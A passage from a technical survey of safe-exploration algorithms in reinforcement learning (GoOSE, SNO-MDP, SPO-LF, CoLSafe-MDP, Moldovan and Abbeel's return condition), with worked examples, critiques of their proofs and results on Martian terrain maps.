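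In the second set of experiments, an agent had to find a safe path from a start to a goal. On 800 random grids with sides of 20 to 90 squares, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE. The Mars test used 64 start-goal pairs on maps from 16 locations. The maps had ten-metre squares and sides of 100 to 150 squares. The table gives the results as percentages of SafeMDP's, averaged with the geometric mean.

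| Quantity | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE clearly beats SafeMDP on all three. Each iteration of either algorithm takes one measurement, so GoOSE's total computing time is about 11% of SafeMDP's. SafeMDP was bound to do worse because it ignores the goal, but the table shows how much work it takes to certify states that the agent will never need.

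The comparison with SafeExpOpt-MDP is less one-sided. GoOSE took about a fifth fewer measurements. It also needed far less computing time per iteration, because SafeExpOpt-MDP solves two planning problems each time. But the cost of GoOSE's exploration route was about 18 times as high. GoOSE sends the agent to whichever useful state is most uncertain, even if it is far away, while SafeExpOpt-MDP takes travel cost into account. For a rover, driving may well use more resources than measuring or computing, and SafeExpOpt-MDP would then be the better choice unless its missing guarantee rules it out.

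Turchetta and colleagues say that GoOSE could easily account for travel by giving lower priority to states far from the agent's current position. This seems right, and their theorem would still apply because it holds for any priority. They did not test this change, so it is unknown how many extra measurements it would require.

Before each test of the Mars agents, the researchers also took 1,000 noisy measurements at random places on the map and used them to adjust the model's settings to the site. A rover on unknown ground might not have such data. The researchers suggest that satellite images could provide it, which is plausible for the steepness of slopes but not for hazards like Spirit's, which lay beneath the surface.

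### When the goal stays out of reach

A goal can drop out of GoOSE's optimistic region because no measurement at accuracy ε could certify a path to it. If the goal is fixed, the agent has no other goal to try and must give up. Shinde and colleagues use GoOSE's way of choosing measurements for a robot that must reach a particular place, and they add an optional step to avoid giving up. A stuck robot can reduce the width factor β by 1% at a time until more states pass the test or β reaches a chosen minimum.

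About 40 reductions bring the width from GoOSE's setting of three standard deviations down to two. By the earlier calculation, this raises the chance that a borderline state is unsafe from 0.14% to 2.3%. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could report the new setting to its user before it moves, so that the user can decide whether the goal is worth the added risk. The robot can also make the reduction by itself, but then only the minimum value of β limits how much safety it gives up.

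### Back to certifying the whole region

Murali and colleagues returned to whole-region exploration in 2026. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, repeatedly measures the most uncertain expander until none remain, then the most uncertain state anywhere in the pessimistic region. It starts optimising reward only when every interval in the region is narrow enough. The fast updates described earlier keep the computing time manageable.

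Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their region grows more cautiously and takes more iterations than one based on a Gaussian process. Their estimate at a square is an average over nearby squares, so it can be wrong by up to L times the averaging distance, however many measurements the agent takes. In their experiments this fixed error is 0.08 on each side of the estimate. With their settings for noise and confidence, ten measurements near a square on the Martian map leave a total uncertainty of about 0.15 on each side, more than half of it from this fixed error.

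Their proof that exploration ends also has a gap. It assumes that the state chosen for measurement always has an interval wider than the stopping threshold. But the stopping rule checks the whole region, while the agent measures only expanders as long as there are any. It could keep measuring an expander whose interval is already narrow while a wide interval elsewhere prevents the phase from ending. GoOSE avoids this by ignoring states whose intervals are already narrow, and the same fix should work here.

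On the Martian map, the policy that CoLSafe-MDP learned earned a mean reward of 0.981, against 0.567 for a version of SNO-MDP that stops exploring early. This suggests that an agent can lose a lot of reward by not certifying enough of the map. But on a synthetic grid of 20 × 20 squares, the best rewards the two methods found were about the same. The Mars result also comes from the experiment with the impossible count of certified states, and Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to make it work at all. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from exploring the whole region.

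## Certifying a region first, then collecting reward

Once an agent has finished certifying a region, it can ignore everything outside that region and look for reward inside it with ordinary reinforcement learning. SNO-MDP, the Wachi and Sui algorithm whose two regions were described earlier, works this way. In their conference slides, Wachi and Sui describe three competing aims: learning what is safe, learning where the reward is, and collecting it. SafeExpOpt-MDP pursued all three at every step and had no guarantee about the final reward. SNO-MDP finishes learning what is safe before it starts to learn where the reward is and collect it, which makes such a guarantee easier to prove.

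### The two phases

Phase one is similar to SafeMDP. The agent repeatedly travels to the most uncertain expander and updates both regions, but it also measures safety and reward at the squares it crosses. The phase ends when every expander's safety interval is narrower than ε.

In phase two the pessimistic region X^- stays fixed. A second Gaussian process gives a best guess μ^r(s) and a standard deviation σ^r(s) for the reward at each state, and the agent plans with the upper bound

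U_t(s) = μ^r_t(s) + √α_t σ^r_t(s),

where α_t sets the width of the reward intervals as β_t does for safety. The plan maximises

J(s) = max over next states s′ in X^- of [U_t(s′) + γ J(s′)].

Planning with upper bounds on reward makes the agent explore without being told to. A high upper bound, such as 0.9, leads the agent to visit a square. If the reward there is about 0.9, the agent has found a good place. If it is lower, the new measurements reduce the bound and the agent goes elsewhere. Inside the certified region, visiting a square with low reward only wastes time, so the agent can be optimistic about reward even though it must be cautious about safety.

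### How close the policy gets to the best one

Wachi and Sui's main theorem compares the agent's policy with the best policy inside R̄_ε(S_0), the set of states that an agent could certify if it knew g to within ε. With high probability, on all but t* time steps,

V^π(s_t) ≥ V*(s_t) − ε_V, where ε_V = V_max · (δ + Σ / R_max).

V^π is the expected discounted reward of the agent's policy, and V* is that of the best policy. R_max is the highest possible reward per step, and V_max = R_max / (1 − γ) is the discounted total from earning R_max forever.

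The first part of the error, V_max · δ, covers the case where the safety intervals are wrong. The proof then counts the whole future reward as lost. The second part is Σ / (1 − γ), where Σ is the remaining uncertainty about the reward of a single step:

Σ = ½ √(C_r α Γ^r / t*).

Γ^r is the maximum information gain for the reward, and C_r depends only on the measurement noise. If R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, then V_max is 100 and the first part of the error is 5. If Σ is also 0.05, the second part is 5, and the policy can fall short of the best one by 10. With the invented values C_r = 1.7, α = 2 and Γ^r = 20, Σ falls to 0.05 after 6,800 steps.

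The exception for t* steps is large. t* is the worst-case length of phase one, counted in moves instead of measurements, so SafeMDP's bound is multiplied by the length of the longest trip across the map. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, the bound was 1.7 million measurements. If the longest trip takes 60 moves, the theorem allows about 100 million moves before its guarantee about reward applies. As with SafeMDP, real runs should be far shorter.

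The proof also seems to have a gap. It uses Σ as a limit on the reward uncertainty at every state, but the result behind it, from Chowdhury and Gopalan, limits the total uncertainty at the states the agent measures. An agent could spend all of phase one near the edge of its region, where safety is most uncertain, and still know little about the reward in the middle. Optimistic planning would then send it to the middle in phase two, so the conclusion probably holds eventually, but after more than t* steps.

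### Stopping when more certificates cannot pay

Phase one in its pure form has the same weakness as SafeMDP, because the agent certifies places whether or not there is anything worth having in them. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test called ES², for early stopping of exploration of safety. After each update, the program plans in an imaginary world with these rules:

- The agent may enter every state in the optimistic region.
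- A state outside the pessimistic region pays the upper bound of its reward.
- A state inside the pessimistic region pays the lower bound of its reward.

These rewards make leaving the pessimistic region as attractive as the data allow. The program then forms a set, Y_t, of the next states that the best plan leads to from each state in the pessimistic region. If Y_t lies entirely inside that region, the best plan stays there even with rewards that favour leaving, and phase one ends.

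Suppose four cells lie in a row. Cells 0 and 1 are in the pessimistic region, and cells 2 and 3 are only in the optimistic one. The reward is between 0.5 and 0.7 in cell 0, between 0.1 and 0.3 in cell 1, and at most 0.2 in cell 2. The agent may stay where it is, and γ = 0.9. Staying in cell 0 forever is worth at least 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0. The table compares this with the value of going to cell 3 and staying there, for three upper bounds on the reward in cell 3.

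| Upper bound in cell 3 | From cell 0: stay, or go to 3 | From cell 1: return to 0, or go to 3 | Phase one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.00 or 7.57 | 5.00 or 8.30 | Continues |
| 0.55 | 5.00 or 4.74 | 5.00 or 5.15 | Continues |
| 0.50 | 5.00 or 4.33 | 5.00 or 4.70 | Ends |

In the middle row, an agent in cell 0 would stay but an agent in cell 1 would leave. The test has to hold from every state in the region, so exploration continues. Exploration ends in the last row, although it is still unknown whether cells 2 and 3 are safe.

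Wachi and Sui's third theorem gives SNO-MDP with ES² the same kind of guarantee as before, with the stopping time in place of t*. Stopping earlier leaves fewer steps without a guarantee but makes Σ larger, since the agent has had less time to learn about the reward.

### A case the early-stopping proof misses

After stopping, the algorithm confines phase two to Y_t instead of the whole pessimistic region. In the last row of the table, the best plan goes to cell 0 from both certified cells, so Y_t contains only cell 0.

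Suppose the reward in cell 1 is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.8. The test uses only the lower bound, so nothing in the table changes and Y_t still contains only cell 0. The agent then stays in cell 0, earning at most 0.7 per step, and never returns to cell 1, even though cell 1 is certified, one move away and possibly better. The proof assumes that the truly best next state is always in Y_t, but the definition of Y_t does not guarantee this when rewards inside the region are still uncertain.

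Letting phase two use the whole pessimistic region would fix this example, but a smaller problem would remain. A shortcut through states of uncertain safety may lead to a certified state whose reward the test underestimates. Both problems disappear once the agent accurately knows the reward inside the pessimistic region, so it would be sensible to apply ES² only then.

The test can also end phase one too soon because SNO-MDP's optimistic region grows by at most one move per update. A high-reward area 20 moves from the seed cannot affect the imaginary plan until after at least 20 updates. Rebuilding the optimistic region from the whole map, as GoOSE does, would avoid this.

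### P-ES²: discounting places that are probably unsafe

ES² assumes that the agent will be able to certify every state in the optimistic region. A state with a 3% chance of being safe counts as fully available, and a high reward there can keep phase one going for a long time. The practical version, P-ES², weighs each state by the probability that it is safe,

p(s) = Pr[g(s) ≥ h],

which the Gaussian process supplies. In the imaginary world, a move to s succeeds with probability p(s). Otherwise the agent lands in a virtual state that pays nothing and has no exit.

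Take the first row of the table again, where the upper bound in cell 3 is 0.9, and suppose that cell 2 is safe with probability 0.9 and cell 3 with probability 0.6. If each risk applies once, on entry, going from cell 1 to cell 3 and staying there is worth

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 9) = 4.55.

This is below the 5.0 from returning to cell 0, so P-ES² ends phase one where ES² would have continued.

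The paper's formula penalizes risk more heavily than this, because it applies p(s) at every step, even when the agent stays where it is. This lowers the value of the same plan to 1.13. A real square doesn't change from safe to unsafe between visits, so applying p(s) only once per square would fit the problem better.

The agent still enters only certified states, so a wrong p(s) can at worst make it stop certifying too early or too late. But the method loses its optimality guarantee, as Wachi and Sui acknowledge. In the example, cells 2 and 3 are both safe with probability 0.54 if their safety is independent, so more often than not the agent would give up a cell that it could have certified and that might give more reward than cell 0.

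### Results on a synthetic grid and on Mars

Wachi and Sui first tested the algorithm on random 20 × 20 grids, where the agent could also observe the squares next to it. SNO-MDP with ES² reached the best possible reward after it switched to phase two. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it had certified too small a region. P-ES² reached a high reward sooner than ES². No method took an unsafe action.

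The second test used a Martian map of 40 × 30 squares with a slope limit of 25 degrees and a smooth random reward. The table gives the total episode reward as a share of what an agent with full knowledge collected.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
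| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.00 | 0 |

Early stopping accounts for most of SNO-MDP's success here. Without it, the algorithm did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, because the total includes all the time the agent spent certifying areas it did not need. A much longer episode would presumably have narrowed the gap, since the certification phase happens only once. ES² and P-ES² differ by only 0.03, which could easily be chance, given that there was one map and no measure of spread.

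The discount factor also helped early stopping. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts 12% as much as an immediate one, so the imaginary plan gains little by leaving for distant states. At γ = 0.99, it counts 82% as much, and the test should take longer to pass.

The certificates assume a fixed safety threshold h. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a time-varying threshold is more useful in a changing environment, such as one with moving obstacles. A state certified against one value of h may fail a stricter one later, and the agent does not recheck it after phase one.

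### SPO-LF: judging squares by what the sensors see

SNO-MDP has to visit places, or at least come very close, to learn about them, and it needs g to change gradually. Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, point out that many hazards change safety abruptly, as a pedestrian standing in the road does for a self-driving car. But a car or rover has sensors that can detect such hazards from a distance.

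Their algorithm, SPO-LF, gives each state s a feature vector φ_s, a list of d numbers from the sensors. The agent sees the features of every state within sensor range but measures safety and reward only where it is. It assumes that safety depends on the features through a generalized linear model,

g(s) = m(φ_sᵀ θ),

where θ is an unknown list of weights and m is a known increasing function, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Two neighbouring squares may have completely different values of g, provided that their features differ too. The method needs no Lipschitz constant. It has no way to detect a hazard that leaves the features unchanged, however, and buried sand like the patch that trapped Spirit could well be one.

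The agent estimates θ from its measurements and gives each visible state the interval

m(φ_sᵀ θ̂) ± β √(φ_sᵀ W⁻¹ φ_s), with W = Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the states it has measured. The interval is narrow when the agent has measured many states with similar features, even if they are far away. With a single feature and 25 measurements at φ = 0.8, W is 16. If m is a straight line, the noise is 0.05 and δ is 0.05, then β is 0.30, and a new state with φ = 0.4 gets an interval of ±0.03 before the agent has been anywhere near it.

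A state is pessimistically safe if its lower bound is at least h and it meets the usual reach and return conditions. States beyond sensor range always pass the optimistic test and never pass the pessimistic one.

SPO-LF has no separate phases for certifying states and collecting reward. It plans for the highest optimistic reward over the optimistic region and takes the best next step that is certified. This rule alone often left the agent standing still, because its preferred step was uncertified and the second-best option was to wait beside it. SPO-LF therefore adds event-triggered safe expansion. Whenever the preferred step is uncertified, the agent goes to the certified state where it would learn most, then resumes the search for reward. Safety and reward depend on the same features, so one measurement improves both estimates.

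### What SPO-LF guarantees

Wachi and colleagues prove that the agent is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and that after a limited number of steps its policy is within

V_max · δ + β_r √(2Hd ln((t + H)/d))

of the best one, where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead and β_r is the value of β for the reward. For H = t = 1,000, d = 5, δ = 0.05 and β_r = 0.30, the error is about 50 + 74, out of a possible reward of 1,000. The number of states does not appear in this expression, though it does affect how long the agent needs to get there. They do not prove that the pessimistic region grows to cover everything it safely could, since the agent learns about safety only when the search for reward leads it to.

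The safety theorem is weaker than it looks. Unlike the width factors for Gaussian processes, β here does not grow with the number of measurements, and it does not account for the number of states. The result behind the theorem seems to cover one state and one set of measurements at a time, so 1 − δ is better read as a guarantee for each check than for a whole run. The proof for curved models also requires enough varied data before exploration starts. Wachi and colleagues supplied 10 measurements in one experiment and 40 in the other.

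### How SPO-LF performed

The first experiment used a grid of 25 × 25 squares, each with five random features, and the agent could see a block of 7 × 7 squares in front of it. Over 100 simulations, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions, while an agent that moved at random took 49 on average and one that ignored safety took 3.4.

One comparison isolates the effect of certifying first by giving a two-phase agent the same features and linear model as SPO-LF. The two-phase agent also reached a near-optimal policy without taking an unsafe action, but it took longer. When what an agent learns from sensor readings in one place applies in another, a separate safety phase appears to waste time.

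SNO-MDP, which used a Gaussian process over positions, did not reach a near-optimal policy. This is weak evidence against the algorithm, because the features were random and neighbouring squares had nothing in common for it to exploit. The difference in computation is more informative. On 150 × 150 grids, the methods based on Gaussian processes did not finish in a reasonable time, whereas the amount of computation in the linear model's main step depends only on the number of features. In tests with fields of view from 1 × 1 to 13 × 13 squares, a wider view sped up learning.

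In the second experiment, an agent in the Safety-Gym simulator had to reach a goal without touching hazards. SPO-LF earned about as much reward as three deep-learning methods that limit safety costs on average. It took no unsafe actions over 200 runs, while the other three all took some as they learned. But Wachi and colleagues gave SPO-LF some advantages by dividing the continuous space into a grid of 50 × 50 squares and building its features from laser readings of the nearest goal and hazard, which nearly reveal the reward and safety directly. They say the method is still far from practical for real continuous tasks.

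### CoLSafe-MDP: averaging nearby measurements

CoLSafe-MDP, from Murali and colleagues, keeps SNO-MDP's two phases and replaces the Gaussian process with something much cheaper. The replacement is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements taken near a state:

ĝ(s) = Σ K(s, s_i) y_i / κ(s), with κ(s) = Σ K(s, s_i).

Here y_i is the reading at state s_i. The weight K is at most 1, and zero for any state further away than a chosen bandwidth λ. The experiments use a box kernel, which gives equal weight to all readings within λ, so two nearby readings of −0.30 and −0.34 give an estimate of −0.32.

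With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

β_t(s) = Lλ + (σ / κ) √(2 (1 + ν) ln(2|S| √(1 + ν) / δ))

of the true value, for every state and every time step, and for reward as well as safety. In this formula σ is the noise level, |S| is the number of states, and ν is the sum of the squared weights.

The first term is the fixed error mentioned earlier. This bias remains because the readings may all come from one side of s, where g can differ from its value at s by up to Lλ. The second term comes from noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The table uses the settings from the Martian experiment: L = 0.08, λ = 1 square, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 1,600 states.

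| Readings within λ | Bias | Noise term | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.270 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.066 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.021 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.087 |

After 100 readings, more data hardly help. Only a smaller λ can reduce the bias, but each estimate then uses fewer readings. On a grid, if λ were smaller than one square, each estimate would depend only on readings from its own square, and the designer could shrink λ until the bias was negligible. The agent would have to measure each square separately, although the Lipschitz test could still certify neighbouring squares it had not visited.

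The program keeps κ, ν and the weighted sum of the readings as running totals for each square. With λ = 1 on a square grid, a new reading changes the totals of five squares, however many readings came before, so an update takes constant time.

The idea comes from CoLSafe, an earlier algorithm for choosing controller settings. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) first replaced SafeOpt's Gaussian process, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) added an optimality proof and tests on a robot arm with seven joints. In simulation, SafeOpt needed about an hour to choose the last of 410 settings, and CoLSafe needed 12.3 seconds. CoLSafe's certified set grew faster at first but stopped growing within 60 rounds, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended up larger. On the real arm, CoLSafe improved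 the controller faster than SafeOpt and had no failures.

### Whether the optimality proof covers the safe region

Murali and colleagues prove safety by the induction described earlier. They also state that after phase one the algorithm's policy is within 2β̄ / (1 − γ) of the best safe policy in value, where β̄ is the accuracy at which exploration stops. Since β̄ must exceed Lλ, this bound is more than 2 × 0.08 / 0.01 = 16 at their settings. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum value is 100.

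The proof of this second claim is incomplete. It uses a lemma from Wachi and Sui that compares the best policy in the pessimistic region with the best policy in R̄_ε(S_0). The lemma works only if the pessimistic region contains all of R̄_ε(S_0). Wachi and Sui prove this coverage, but Murali and colleagues do not. Without it, the best safe policy may depend on a place the agent never certified, and narrow intervals inside the region do not show how much reward is missing.

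Baumann and colleagues prove coverage for the earlier CoLSafe, which doesn't have to account for movement. CoLSafe stops only when the intervals are narrow and the certified set has stopped growing. CoLSafe-MDP requires only the first condition. Adding the second would probably make the same proof work for CoLSafe-MDP, with the reach and return conditions handled as in SafeMDP.

Even so, the guarantee would cover a limited area. A square would be guaranteed certification only if a certified neighbour exceeded the threshold by 2β̄ + L, which is more than 0.24 at these settings. The slope limit on the Martian map is 29 degrees, so the neighbour would have to slope by less than about 17 degrees. A rover might certify steeper ground in practice, but this would not be guaranteed.

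### Checking the Martian results

CoLSafe-MDP finished exploration in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. But phase two took CoLSafe-MDP 35.04 seconds and SNO-MDP 75.85, so CoLSafe-MDP was only about 2.4 times as fast over the whole run.

As noted earlier, CoLSafe-MDP cannot have certified 1,979 states, because the map has only 1,600 squares. About 1,333 of those are safe, so if SNO-MDP's count of 674 is correct, CoLSafe-MDP certified at most about twice as many safe squares, not "nearly three times" as many. SNO-MDP also ran with ES², which is meant to leave ground uncertified when it seems to offer no reward, so its smaller region doesn't show that its estimator is worse. The low reward of SNO-MDP's policy is a more serious problem, and would be consistent with the ways ES² can stop too early.

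One change to SNO-MDP's settings reduced the length scale for safety from two squares, as in Wachi and Sui's synthetic test, to one, so the agent learned less about nearby squares from each measurement. SNO-MDP's intervals extended about two standard deviations each way.

SNO-MDP had one safety violation while exploring, and CoLSafe-MDP had none. One violation on one map is weak evidence of a difference, especially since SNO-MDP's intervals of two standard deviations do not give a guarantee for the whole run. CoLSafe-MDP's intervals do, if L is correct. With L = 0.08 per square, the ground must take at least seven squares to steepen from level to 29 degrees. Murali and colleagues do not report whether their map of the terrain around an impact crater meets that condition.

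## Returning with a chosen probability when transitions are uncertain

The region methods described so far mostly assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. A real rover can skid, or find that a slope it meant to climb on the way home is too steep. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for both problems by requiring that the agent be able to return home with at least a chosen probability p. This requirement applies to the agent's policy rather than to individual states.

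### The return condition

Suppose that an operator may recall the agent after any step, each time with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.999, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. Until then the agent follows an exploration policy π_o, and afterwards it follows a return policy π_r. The exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy π_r for which

E_b [ E_{π_o, P} [ H(S_T, π_r, P) ] ] ≥ p.

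Here P is the transition probabilities of one possible environment, and the belief b assigns a probability to each possible environment. T is the time of the recall, and S_T is the agent's state at that time. H is the probability that the agent, following π_r from S_T, ever reaches its home state s_0 in environment P.

The formula contains two averages. The inner one is over chance events within a single environment, such as skids and the timing of the recall. The outer one is over environments, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Suppose a rover assigns 90% probability to firm ground, where it would get home 99% of the time, and 10% to soft ground, where it would get home 40% of the time. The overall probability of getting home is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.93, so the policy is acceptable at p = 0.90 but not at p = 0.95.

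Since only the total probability of return matters, a policy that is certain to trap the rover on one kind of ground can still pass at p = 0.98 if that kind of ground is at most 2% likely under the rover's belief. If the belief is wrong, the real probability of return may be much lower than p.

A return condition can also rule out beneficial changes. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut and colleagues use, the agent cannot return from Heaven or Hell. If it had the option of staying where it was, this condition would make it choose that option.

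### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel considered three simpler definitions of safety and found a counterexample to each. The first labels individual states and actions as safe or unsafe and lets the agent use only the safe ones. Their counterexample to this definition has a home state S, a second state B and a state E that the agent cannot leave. In S, action a leads to B with probability 0.8 and to E with probability 0.2. In B, action c keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and sends it to E with probability 0.1. The agent also has actions that carry no risk.

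A policy that takes a once and then uses only riskless actions can return home with probability 0.8. A policy that takes a and then keeps repeating c eventually ends up in E. With γ = 0.99, it would get home after only about 8% of recalls. Both policies take a in S and visit B, so calling either that action or state B safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of the policies.

Forbidding c would not be enough. An agent that gets home from B can take a again, and its chance of surviving three such trips is 0.8³, or 51%. The risk depends on how many times the agent takes a, and a list of permitted actions does not limit that.

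The second definition requires only that a return route exist in each likely environment. In the counterexample, the agent goes from S to B, and the way back leads through either U or L. Both are equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which is right. A return route certainly exists, but any return policy the agent chooses has only a 50% chance of following it. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition avoids this mistake by requiring one return policy for all possible environments.

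The third definition replaces the uncertain environment with an average of the possible environments. Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample with two equally likely environments, where repeating a certain action is unsafe in both but safe in their average.

For example, suppose a rover is 80% sure that the only pass on its way home is open. If the pass is closed, it stays closed however often the rover tries it. But the average environment gives every attempt a fresh 80% chance, so five failures in a row have a probability of only 0.03%, and a rover that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. The average environment therefore gives a return probability of 100%, when the correct figure is 80%.

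Planners that use learned models can make a similar mistake, which *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) calls the "mean trap". A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If an agent crossing thin ice may reach the other side or fall through, the prediction lies between the two and shows no fall.

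In their example, the direct route over the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and loses the 50-step episode. The expected time is therefore 30 steps, compared with 20 for a detour. Their planner samples several futures for each plan and averages the number of steps they take, so it chooses the detour. The average that misleads the planner here is over chance outcomes, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample it is over beliefs about the environment.

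### When a region is still enough

The first counterexample seems to rule out any definition of safety based on a region. Moldovan and Abbeel used it against earlier methods for linear systems, but SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues published four years later, also relies on a region.

The counterexample does not apply to SafeMDP because every action leads to one known state. A move that works once works every time, so repeating it adds no risk. The only uncertainty is about g, and δ covers that for the whole run, however often the agent visits a state. A certified way back either exists or it doesn't, so a set of states can record everything the agent needs to know.

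*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely when regions are not enough. A shield is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those it does not allow. Heck and colleagues assume that the shield has access to the transition probabilities and must keep the probability of reaching a bad state at or below a limit.

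If the limit is zero, a fixed list of allowed actions for each state prevents every unsafe policy and never interferes with a safe one. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both, even if it remembers everything the agent has done.

Their proof uses an environment in which chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to a bad state, and its probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 50%. An agent that chooses the bad action on only one side, whether left or right, meets this limit, but one that chooses it on both sides does not.

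When an agent on the left proposes the bad action, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done on the right. Allowing the bad action on both sides lets an unsafe policy through, but blocking it on either side interferes with a safe policy. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) had pointed out that choices from individually safe policies can combine into an unsafe one.

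A region can therefore work even when transitions are random, as long as the agent accepts no risk from that randomness. If the agent accepts some risk, a sufficiently cautious region is still safe but excludes some acceptable policies. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, such a region would exclude action a, and the agent would never reach B. Their objection gives good reason to expect region methods to miss opportunities, but it does not show that these methods are unsafe.

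### Why the exact condition is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard in general. An efficient method that worked in every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3SAT, into a question about finding a way home. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes at least one option true in every clause. The corresponding environment works like this:

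1. The agent's home is a state D. It moves from D to a state S and waits there for the recall.
2. The way back from S to D has one stage for each clause, and each stage has three states, one for each option.
3. The agent can leave one of these states only if its option is true.
4. The agent believes that all combinations of true and false are equally likely.

To get home, the agent must pass through a true option at every stage. This is possible in at least one environment exactly when the formula has a solution. A program that determines whether the agent's chance of getting home is above zero would therefore solve 3SAT.

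This shows only that checking a given policy is hard. In the construction, the agent may also stay at D forever, which is always safe, so an acceptable policy exists. Forcing the agent to leave D would extend the result to the problem of deciding whether an acceptable policy exists.

The result gives little information about how hard realistic cases are. With 20 variables and a single solution, the agent's chance of getting home is about one in a million, far below any p a designer would choose. Ordinary terrain may also be much easier than a map built from a logic puzzle.

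In a workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel show that if the agent knows the transition probabilities, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty therefore comes from choosing one return policy for many possible environments, rather than from random outcomes alone.

### A stricter condition that a computer can handle

Moldovan and Abbeel calculate a lower bound on the return probability and require that bound to be at least p. This rules out every policy whose return probability is below p, but also some whose return probability is high enough.

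The calculation uses the average transition probabilities, P̄ = E_b[P], with a penalty for uncertain moves. The penalty is needed because the average environment is too optimistic, as the mountain pass showed. Let V_P(s′) be the probability of getting home from state s′ in environment P. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the correct average is

E_b[P V_P] = P̄ E_b[V_P] + E_b[(P − P̄) V_P].

The average environment includes only the first term. The second term accounts for the link between a move's probability and what happens after it. In the pass example, the environments where an attempt fails are also the ones where later attempts fail.

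The second term is hard to calculate, but V_P is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1. Where P − P̄ is positive, its product with V_P is at least 0. Where P − P̄ is negative, the product is at least P − P̄. The second term, added up over all next states, is therefore never lower than

c(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E_b[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − P̄(s′ | s, a))].

The correction c is zero for a move whose probabilities the agent knows and negative otherwise. The theorem in the conference version mistakenly has "max" instead of "min", which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The algorithm in the same version correctly uses "min".

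The program then solves two problems in turn. The first is the return problem, which finds the best return policy and a lower bound v(s) on the probability of getting home from each state:

v(s_0) = 1, and v(s) = max over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̄(s′ | s, a) v(s′)] for all other states.

The second is the exploration problem. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus exploration bonus, subject to

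E_{π_o, P̄} [ Σ_t γ^t ((1 − γ) v(S_t) + γ c(S_t, A_t)) ] ≥ p,

where A_t is the action at step t. The factor (1 − γ)γ^t is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the first part averages v over all possible recall times. The second part is the penalty for uncertain moves on the way out.

The return policy affects the exploration problem only through v, so the program can compute that policy before it solves for exploration. Linear programming can solve both the return problem, which is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the exploration problem, which is a constrained one.

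The correction can be checked on the mountain pass. If the pass is open with probability q and a failed attempt leaves the rover where it is, then c = −2q(1 − q). At q = 0.8, this is −0.32, and the return problem gives

v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v,

so v = 0.6. The table compares this bound with the correct probability for several values of q.

| Probability that the pass is open | Correct return probability | Average environment | Lower bound v |
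|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The bound doubles the probability of failure, as in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid examples, where the way back has an 80% chance of being open. Their agent refused the move at p = 1 and took it when p was 0.6 or lower.

The same approach can enforce other limits, such as a deadline for returning or a maximum probability of leaving a predefined safe set. It also works with any exploration method that adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

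### What the agent does at each step

After every move, the agent updates its belief and solves both problems again. The best exploration policy usually chooses between some actions at random, which made the agent wander inefficiently in the experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the safest of the proposed actions.

Before each new plan, the pseudocode sets s_0 to the agent's current state, so the condition is about returning to that state rather than to where the agent started. At p = 1 the difference does not matter, because a chain of certain returns leads all the way back. At p = 0.98, each new plan may accept up to a 2% risk of not returning, and these risks can add up over thousands of steps. The probability of getting back to the original starting point may therefore be much lower than p.

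### The grid and Mars experiments

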